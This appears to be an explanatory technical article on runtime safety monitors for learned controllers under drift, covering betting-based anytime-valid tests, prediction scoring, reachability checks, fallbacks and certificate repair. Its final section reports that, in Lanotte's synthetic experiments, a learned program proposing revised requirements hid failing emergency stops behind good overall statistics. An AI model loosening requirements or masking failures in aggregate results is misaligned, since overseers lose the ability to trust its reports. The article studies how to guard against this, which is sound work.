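An engineer who knows the number of tests in advance can make each one stricter. With 18 tests, for example, each could have a false-alarm rate of 0.28 percent. This method is impractical for a monitor that tests ten times a second for an unknown number of months. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, no matter how often the monitor checks the result or when the run ends.

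### Turning each change into a bet

Cao and colleagues' monitor is a test of this kind. Let B be the current value of the barrier function and δ the change in this value at the next step. The non-increase condition holds if the expected value of δ is never above zero. The monitor keeps a running product M, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each step by

1 + λδ

The monitor chooses the stake λ, from 0 to 1/B inclusive, before it measures δ. Since B cannot fall below zero, the factor cannot be negative. M grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls.

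If the non-increase condition holds, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, whatever the stake. M is then like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and can place only fair or unfavourable bets. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent, α is 0.05 and the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 20.

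If every run stops as soon as M reaches 20, the average final value of M is still at most 1, because fair or unfavourable bets cannot raise it. If more than 5 percent of the runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1, so at most 5 percent can reach it.

### An example with numbers

The simplest stake is 1/B. The factor is then the new value of B divided by the old one, so M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. Cao and colleagues call this version direct monitoring.

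If B starts at 0.02 and α is 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when B reaches 0.4. This takes 32 steps if B grows by 10 percent per step, and 152 if it grows by 2 percent. At ten steps per second, the alarm comes after 3.2 seconds in the first case and 15.2 in the second.

The alarm threshold depends heavily on B's starting value. If B starts at 0.06, the monitor raises an alarm only when B reaches 1.2. But the system may already be outside the safe region once B reaches 1, and if B never exceeds 1, the monitor never raises an alarm.

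Direct monitoring also loses evidence while B falls. For example, a vehicle might first move away from an obstacle, reducing B from 0.02 to 0.002 and M from 1 to 0.1. If B then grows by 10 percent per step, the alarm takes 56 steps instead of 32.

Cao and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive stake that depends on recent changes in B. The monitor adds these changes up, giving older ones less weight, and divides the total by a similar sum of their squares. In the experiments, the weight of a change halved about every eight steps. If the total is negative, the stake is zero, so M does not shrink while B keeps falling. With perfectly steady growth from the start, the adaptive version raises the alarm one step later than direct monitoring, because it has no data for its first stake.

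### Detection and false alarms in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested both versions with an α of 5 percent. For each system, they simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table gives the highest alarm rate for any starting state and the share of starting states with a rate above 5 percent.

| System | Certificate | Highest rate, direct | Highest rate, adaptive | States above 5%, direct | States above 5%, adaptive |
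|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable system | valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with added force | invalid | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Learned controller and barrier | invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

Both versions stayed below the limit when the certificates were valid. With invalid certificates, the adaptive version detected problems from far more starting states. Direct monitoring of the oscillator reached 100 percent only because some runs started with a very small B. If B starts at 0.001, it only has to rise to 0.02.

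In the last row, the certificate was wrong from the beginning because the researchers had trained it on samples without proving it. An alarm therefore does not show that the operating conditions have changed.

### A threshold that changes during the run

For a run with a fixed maximum of K steps, Cao and colleagues also let the threshold vary. At step t it is

a^(K − t) / α

If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α by the end of the run, so short disturbances, such as a drone's oscillations after take-off, are less likely to trigger an alarm. If a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, so early alarms need less evidence.

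The next table shows direct monitoring with three thresholds in the earlier example, with α = 0.05 and K = 400. The values of a come from the paper's main experiments.

| Threshold | At the start | At the end | Limit on false alarms | Alarm with 10% growth | Alarm with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | about 1,090 | 20 | 5% | 6.7 s | 23.5 s |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 5% | 3.2 s | 15.2 s |
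| Rising | about 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% | 2.2 s | 11.6 s |

B reaches 1 after 4.2 seconds with 10 percent growth and after 19.8 seconds with 2 percent growth. In both cases, the falling-threshold alarm comes later, so the system may already have left the safe region.

The rising threshold saves time but allows more false alarms. Cao and colleagues prove that for any threshold fixed in advance, if it is below 1/α at any step, the false-alarm probability exceeds α in some cases.

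### A robot policy with six faults

The most realistic test used π0.5, a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. In a simulator, it opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the robot arm left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues trained a barrier function for each task on 20 fault-free runs.

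The test then introduced six faults. Three rotated the policy's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with motors that did not respond to small commands. The other two pushed the robot's hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. None of these faults grew gradually, so the test does not show how the monitor would respond to slow wear.

The table compares the three thresholds over 180 faulty runs. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

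| Threshold | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 | 12 |
| Falling | 63 | 65 | 12 |
| Constant | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Rising | 137 | 19 | 10 |

The rising threshold prevented the most exits and reduced completed tasks by only two, mainly because the faulty robot rarely succeeded anyway. The drawback of early alarms is clearer with the 10-newton push. No arm left the workspace under this push, but the monitor stopped 15 of the 30 runs, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. These stops may not have been false alarms in the statistical sense, because the push could have made the certificate invalid, but they were still unnecessary for the operator.

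None of the 30 fault-free runs caused an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. For the rising threshold, the theory guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most about 27 percent, since α was 10 percent in this test.

Computing the barrier value and updating the monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1 percent of the control period at 20 commands a second.

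### A limit on false alarms says nothing about misses

A monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy Ville's inequality. The α in the guarantee does not limit the number of missed violations or the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful change and the resulting alarm.

In the experiments, many violations went undetected. With the falling threshold, only about 47 percent of the runs with each invalid certificate caused an alarm. Some of the others may never have reached a state where the non-increase condition fails, and so contained no evidence of the problem. But the learned controller left the safe region in 42.9 percent of its runs, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 22.7 percent. In some robot runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than 2 seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence.

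A monitor can also miss slow changes. If B grows by 0.5 percent per step, M reaches only about 7.4 after 400 steps. Cao and colleagues' monitor resets M to 1 at the start of every run, so a vehicle could make the same journey every day for years without an alarm. The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately. With α = 0.05 and 50 runs a day, the guarantee allows an average of up to 2.5 false alarms a day.

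Giacobbe and colleagues developed a similar monitor for runs of unlimited length, which limits the probability of an alarm before the certificate's condition first fails. This suits drift, because a certificate may hold for months before it becomes invalid. The monitor can start new running products at any time, and it raises the alarm when their weighted total is high enough. A recently started product has not lost value over the months while the certificate was valid. However, the guarantee about early alarms does not limit the detection delay either.

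### Scoring a model's predictions

A monitor can also test the model behind a proof directly. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the agreement between a model's predictions and the system's behaviour. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then scores this prediction against the state that follows.

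The monitor can use the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. It squares these differences and adds them up, so lower scores are better. If a model predicts a 25 percent chance that the robot will slip on flat ground, it scores 0.125 after a forward step and 1.125 after a slip. Its average score is 0.375 if the robot slips in 25 percent of its steps, and 0.475 if it slips in 35 percent.

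The monitor calculates an interval around the average score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, the interval contains the true expected average at every step of an unlimited run. The method requires the monitor to observe the full state and the score to have a fixed range, but it needs no assumptions about how the system's behaviour changes over time.

This generality makes the method slower at detecting a specific fault. According to the formula for the interval, the method would need about 760 steps to distinguish an average of 0.475 from 0.375. A betting monitor that multiplies M by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a forward step would typically need about 130 steps.

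Long periods of good predictions also hide a new fault, because the interval is for the average over the whole run. After 100,000 accurate steps, 1,000 steps with a 35 percent slip rate raise the expected average by only about 0.001. To detect drift, an engineer would therefore have to restart the monitor regularly, and each restart adds another chance of error.

Henzinger and colleagues also compared pairs of models on eight standard test systems. On five of them, the monitor took between 71 and 105 observations on average to decide that a model with added noise was worse than the true one. On the other three, it reached no decision within 1,000 observations. The basic monitor took about 0.20 milliseconds per observation with ten possible outcomes and 0.26 with a million.

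A proof may still hold when the monitor's score is poor, since the proof may not depend on the wrong predictions. A weighted version of the monitor gives more weight to chosen states and transitions. For example, if a proof assumes that the system can never leave a certain group of safe states, a transition out of that group can count far more than other errors.

### Testing a whole set of models

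A model learned from limited data is almost never exactly right, so a monitor that tests it will eventually find an error. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore test whether the system fits at least one model in a set (*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, 2026).

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. The models allow each move to succeed with a probability between 65 and 85 percent. The monitor may use only bets whose expected factor is at most 1 for every probability in this range. For instance, it can multiply M by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure, because the expected factor is highest at 85 percent, where it is 0.995. If wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 95 percent and the agent always moves right, M reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

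The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm to α, however long the monitor runs. It requires a finite number of states and actions, so an engineer must divide a continuous quantity such as speed into ranges. The true probabilities may change at every step as long as they stay within the set. This suits a proof that covers a range of operating conditions, because drift within that range should not cause an alarm.

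The example also shows a weakness of monitors that use only prediction scores. When there is wind, moves to the right succeed in 95 percent of cases and moves to the left in 55 percent. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall success rate is 75 percent, the same as a model without wind predicts, so the score does not reveal the wind. A monitor that also uses the agent's position can detect it.

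In a version with 13 cells, where the agent chose "left" 90 percent of the time, a monitor that used the position needed about 350 steps. One that used only prediction scores needed about 1,200, and one that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100. Even a monitor given the wind in advance needed about 130.

Kurečka and colleagues tested the method on 23 simulated systems, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each combination of system and model. They compared the monitors on about 210,000 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their general version, which does not use positions, missed 5.0 percent of these runs. The score-based monitor missed 15.8 percent, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5 percent. These figures exclude roughly a tenth of the runs with a wrong model, in which even the fully informed monitor had too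 little evidence to raise an alarm.

False-alarm rates stayed below 5 percent in every case where the system fitted the models. On the slowest system, average computing time per step ranged from 0.02 milliseconds for the simplest monitor to 6.5 milliseconds for the new one.

### Checking the certificate just ahead of the system

All of these statistical monitors need evidence to accumulate before they can detect a failure. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that instead checks a certificate during operation for the states the system could reach soon. The paper applies this method to systems that have no random disturbances and use neural networks as barrier functions.

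At each observation, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time. This requires a model of the system's motion and limits on its commands, but no access to the controller. A verifier then checks the certificate in this region, which takes less computation than checking all possible states, most of which the system will never visit.

When a check is repeated during operation, each result must stay valid while it is being computed and until the next one replaces it. If observations are ε seconds apart and the guaranteed warning time is h seconds, each check therefore covers h + 2ε seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a warning time of 7 seconds, it covers 7.2 seconds.

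If the model contains the real motion and every check finishes in time, a positive result proves that the certificate's condition will hold along the system's path for the next h seconds. Unlike the limit α, this guarantee rules out missed violations. It does not limit false alarms, because the calculated region also contains states the system will not visit.

A test of the monitor simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control period of 0.1 seconds. For one network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full check before deployment had not finished after two hours. During operation, the monitor flagged this network's certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

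The average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step for all networks, but the guarantee depends on the slowest check, which must finish within 100 milliseconds. Henzinger and colleagues point out that checks can take longer when the system is near the edge of the certified region, where a late result is also most dangerous.

The main limitation under drift is that the checks depend on the model. If the satellite's thrusters became stronger than the model allows, its real path could leave the calculated region while the certificate still passed the checks. A statistical monitor could also test whether the measured motion still fits the model, but it would again need time to gather evidence.

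## Is there enough time to respond after an alarm?

An alarm prevents a violation only if detecting the harmful change, computing a response and using the fallback to make the machine safe together take less time than the change takes to cause the violation. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends that developers report the time from a detectable fault to the protective response. This time includes delays in sensing, data transfer, computation and the motors, so it covers more than the monitor's own computing time.

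In the barrier example from the last section, the alarm comes when the barrier value B reaches 0.4, and the system cannot leave the safe region before B reaches 1. The table shows how much time this leaves for a response.

| Growth of B per step | Alarm | B reaches 1 | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 s | 4.2 s | 1.0 s |
| 4% | 7.7 s | 10.0 s | 2.3 s |
| 2% | 15.2 s | 19.8 s | 4.6 s |

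A fallback that needs 2 seconds is certain to finish in time at 2 and 4 percent growth, provided B grows no faster during the fallback than it did before. At 10 percent growth it may finish too late, even though the alarm comes much earlier.

An engineer can also work backwards from the time the fallback needs. At 10 percent growth, the alarm must come within 2.2 seconds. Lowering the alarm threshold for the monitor's running product from 20 to 7 brings the alarm forward to 2.1 seconds, but raises the limit on false alarms from 5 to about 14 percent. A fallback that needs only 0.9 seconds would also finish in time, without more false alarms.

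Gaps this short leave time only for a response prepared in advance. Repairing a certificate or retraining a controller takes seconds to hours, so the machine must already be in its fallback until that is done.

### Switching controllers during operation

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested controller switching on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons had learned a left turn from 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The researchers then put obstacles in the robot's way.

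Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool calculated the positions the robot could reach in the near future under the network's control. If any of these overlapped with an obstacle, a simple controller took over and steered around the obstacle at a constant distance. The tool kept checking the network, which resumed control once its calculated path was clear.

A longer lookahead detects obstacles earlier, but it takes more computing time and makes the calculated set less precise, so the robot switches to the simple controller sooner than necessary. In tests, increasing the lookahead from 10 to 30 calculation steps raised the time under the simple controller from 21 to 29 seconds and the length of the whole run from 78 to about 89 seconds. Even with 10 steps, the checks averaged less than 0.2 seconds only when the tool used its simpler approximations.

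Some results can arrive late even when the average check time is below 0.2 seconds. Even if every check takes exactly 0.2 seconds, each result stays in use until 0.4 seconds after its measurement. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot travels almost 9 cm in that time. The lookahead must cover these 0.4 seconds plus the time the simple controller needs to turn the robot away.

The robot model includes only position and direction, and the robot reaches any commanded speed at once, so there is no braking distance or motor delay that could drift. Yang and colleagues also assume that the simple controller is safe, but they point out that this controller could take the robot into a state from which the network cannot recover.

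### The fallback can drift too

A fallback usually depends on the same brakes, motors and power supply as the learned controller, so the wear that causes an alarm can also slow the response to it. If full braking takes 2 seconds with new brakes, it takes 2.5 seconds with worn brakes that deliver 80 percent of the original force. In the barrier example with 4 percent growth, 2.3 seconds remain after the alarm, so the fallback is in time with new brakes but may be too late with worn ones.

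Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback for the worst conditions in which it may have to act. This is often easier than verifying the network, because a manoeuvre such as full braking has a simple formula, and a proof can cover a range of braking rates. However, the fallback takes longer in worse conditions, so the alarm has to come earlier. If the brakes may lose half their original force, the alarm has to leave 4 seconds for the fallback. At 4 percent growth, lowering the alarm threshold from 20 to 10 leaves 4.1 seconds, but raises the limit on false alarms from 5 to 10 percent.

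A fallback can also fail because it shares a computer or network connection with the program it is supposed to replace. *Physical AI* describes tests for this in which engineers shut down the main program, cut the network, or freeze the monitoring loop while its "still running" signal continues. These tests can run on the real control electronics with a simulated machine, but only physical trials show how the complete machine stops. For a machine in long service, those trials should include worn parts and the heaviest permitted load.

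### Checking the network again

If the inputs or the network's weights have changed, the system can repeat the verification. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, speed this up by reusing earlier results.

In one example, a small network receives an input between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. A rough calculation gives a possible output range of 0 to 13, which goes above the limit but doesn't prove that the actual output does. If the program splits the inputs at −1, the two output ranges are 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, so the network passes.

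The program spends most of its time calculating output ranges for smaller and smaller pieces. The inputs usually change only a little from one moment to the next, so the program can keep its old splits and recalculate only the pieces that need it. If an earlier result had enough margin to allow for a small change, the program can accept the change without recalculating. If only the network's last layer has changed, the results for the earlier layers remain valid.

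These methods made verification up to 100 times faster. If the 20-minute aircraft check mentioned earlier were sped up as much, it would take 12 seconds, and the allowance for the slowly growing control period would fall from 40 milliseconds to 0.4. This is optimistic, because the 100-fold speedup was the best result and came from other networks. Even 12 seconds would be too long for the barrier example.

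Wei and Liu require the network to pass each check before the system uses its output. If the network fails, the system must stop and someone must repair the network. Wei and Liu leave the repair step to future work. For a moving machine, stopping again means switching to a fallback. As with the car controllers, the network check also needs a separate proof about the machine's motion.

### Repairing part of a certificate

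*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with obstacles that appear after deployment. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and barrier certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries three repairs in turn.

1. It changes only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate. The conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, so a standard optimisation program can solve them quickly.
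2. If no suitable weights exist, it also adjusts the controller inside the box.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate for the box.

In the first two stages, the program checks the conditions at the points of a grid, with a margin large enough to cover all the states in between. After any repair, it must also show that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

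The researchers added obstacles one after another to four small simulated systems. "Failed" in the table means that retraining gave no result within two hours.

| System | Obstacle | Local repair | Retraining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | first | 68 s | 1,516 s |
| | third | 14 s | failed |
| Benchmark B2 | first | 50 s | 1,310 s |
| | third | 11 s | failed |
| Mountain car | first | 322 s | 1,114 s |
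| | third | 29 s | failed |
| Pendulum | first | 932 s | failed |
| | third | 86 s | failed |

Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times, but this covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, where the speed-ups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. Later repairs were usually faster because each started from the previous one. Even the fastest repair took 11 seconds, longer than the 1.0 to 4.6 seconds left in the barrier example.

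The size of the box also matters. For the mountain car's third obstacle, the first stage took 12 seconds with the standard box. A box with a 20 percent wider margin around the obstacle took 95 seconds, and one with a 40 percent wider margin needed more than 400 seconds of retraining. With a 40 percent narrower margin, the first two stages failed.

A repair saves computing time only if the obstacle stays for many runs, so a shield is the better choice for a short-lived obstacle. On B1 with one obstacle, a shield needed 270 seconds of computing time over 200 runs, or about 1.35 seconds per run. The repair took 68 seconds and was needed only once, so after about 50 runs it had used less computing time than the shield.

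These results do not apply to worn brakes. A new obstacle changes where the machine may go but not how it moves, so the old certificate remains valid outside the box. Weaker brakes change the motion wherever the machine brakes, so the old certificate may fail anywhere. In principle, the first stage could recalculate the last layer for all states using a new motion model. That would require knowing the new braking rate and, judging by the effect of larger boxes, could take much longer.

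### When interventions are limited

Operators cannot retrain a system after every alarm, because retraining costs money and takes time. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for programs that classify images. Its controller chooses among seven actions, including making a small adjustment, returning to an earlier model, and retraining. Each action has a price, and the controller must wait between major interventions.

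The controller also requests correct labels for a random sample of recent images and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound exceeds 20 percent, the controller hands images over to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The table gives the results for a stream of medical images whose source changes from one hospital to another.

| Method | Detection delay (steps) | Recovery time (steps) | Total cost |
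|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without a response | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retraining on a fixed schedule | 35 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Constant adaptation | 18 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Chosen actions, no error bound | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Chosen actions with error bound | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

All the methods received the same monitoring signals, and most detected the change after about 20 steps. Recovery took several times as long as detection even with the best method, so a faster alarm alone would have saved little time.

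The paper's figures do not fit its definitions. It defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is back within the limit. The method with the error bound took 62 steps to recover, yet the paper reports that its error rate never exceeded the limit. The labels also arrive 50 steps late, so the bound cannot reveal a sudden change until 50 steps after it happens. The ranking of the methods is therefore tentative.

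The study's relevance to control is also indirect because its data are image streams. A car keeps moving after it hands over control, so the person taking over can't delay a response the way someone reviewing images can.

### Retraining can hide a worn machine

Another disadvantage of retraining after every deviation, *Physical AI* points out, is that the controller may learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. For example, a train normally brakes from 20 m/s at 0.6 m/s². As its brakes weaken, engineers retrain the controller to apply them harder, so routine stops stay the same.

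| Maximum braking (m/s²) | Brake command in a routine stop | Routine stopping distance | Emergency stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 333 m | 200 m |
| 0.8 | 75% | 333 m | 250 m |
| 0.65 | 92% | 333 m | 308 m |

A monitor that measures only routine stops would not detect that the emergency stopping distance has grown by more than half. If the maximum deceleration falls to 0.55 m/s², even full braking takes 364 m, and routine stops suddenly become too long.

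The remedy is to compare commands with the machine's response. If a command of 75 percent produces only 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.75, the brakes have lost a fifth of their force. Engineers can set a repair limit for this ratio before deployment and keep it when they retrain the controller. *Physical AI* also distinguishes between causes. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failures on a new kind of bottle cap may justify more training.

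Retraining also changes the software that earlier timing tests covered. New weights, firmware or controller settings can each invalidate a timing result, so engineers must rerun the affected tests before the machine returns to service.

### Changing the requirement instead

A monitor also stops reporting violations if someone loosens the requirement. This is sometimes justified, for example when a hospital ward changes its staffing or sensors and the old response time is no longer suitable. But Lanotte (2026) points out in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* that a monitor alone cannot distinguish an outdated requirement from a real loss of safety.

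Lanotte's framework lets an AI system propose new requirements, while a separate program decides whether to adopt them. The designer chooses which triggers and responses no revision may remove, and sets the permitted range of time limits and success rates. Only cases that arise after the program has selected a proposal count as evidence for it, so a proposal cannot be adopted just because it fits past data.

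A revision also cannot change the result of cases that began before it took effect. If a vehicle must stop within 2 seconds and takes 2.3, the stop remains a failure even if a limit of 2.5 seconds comes into force while the vehicle is still braking. Without this rule, a system could erase a violation before the monitor recorded it.

Protected cases also need their own statistics. Suppose a vehicle makes 950 routine stops and 50 emergency stops under a proposed limit of 2.5 seconds. All the routine stops meet the limit, but 30 of the emergency stops do not. The success rate is 97 percent overall but only 40 percent for emergency stops. In Lanotte's synthetic experiments, a learned program that ranked proposals by their overall results produced this kind of hidden failure, although nobody had designed it to deceive.

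If 98 percent of emergency stops succeed, it takes about 235 stops to show with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is above 90 percent, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. Collecting that many at one stop a day takes almost eight months, and repeated decisions require more data. Lanotte's guarantee covers the cases already collected and extends to future ones only if conditions remain stable, which they do not under continuing drift.

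Statistical support shows that the machine can meet the new limit, but not that the limit is safe. If the machine would hit an obstacle when it takes 2.5 seconds to stop, a 2.5-second limit is unsafe however often the machine meets it. The designer has to derive the longest permissible stopping time from the hazard before anyone proposes a new limit.
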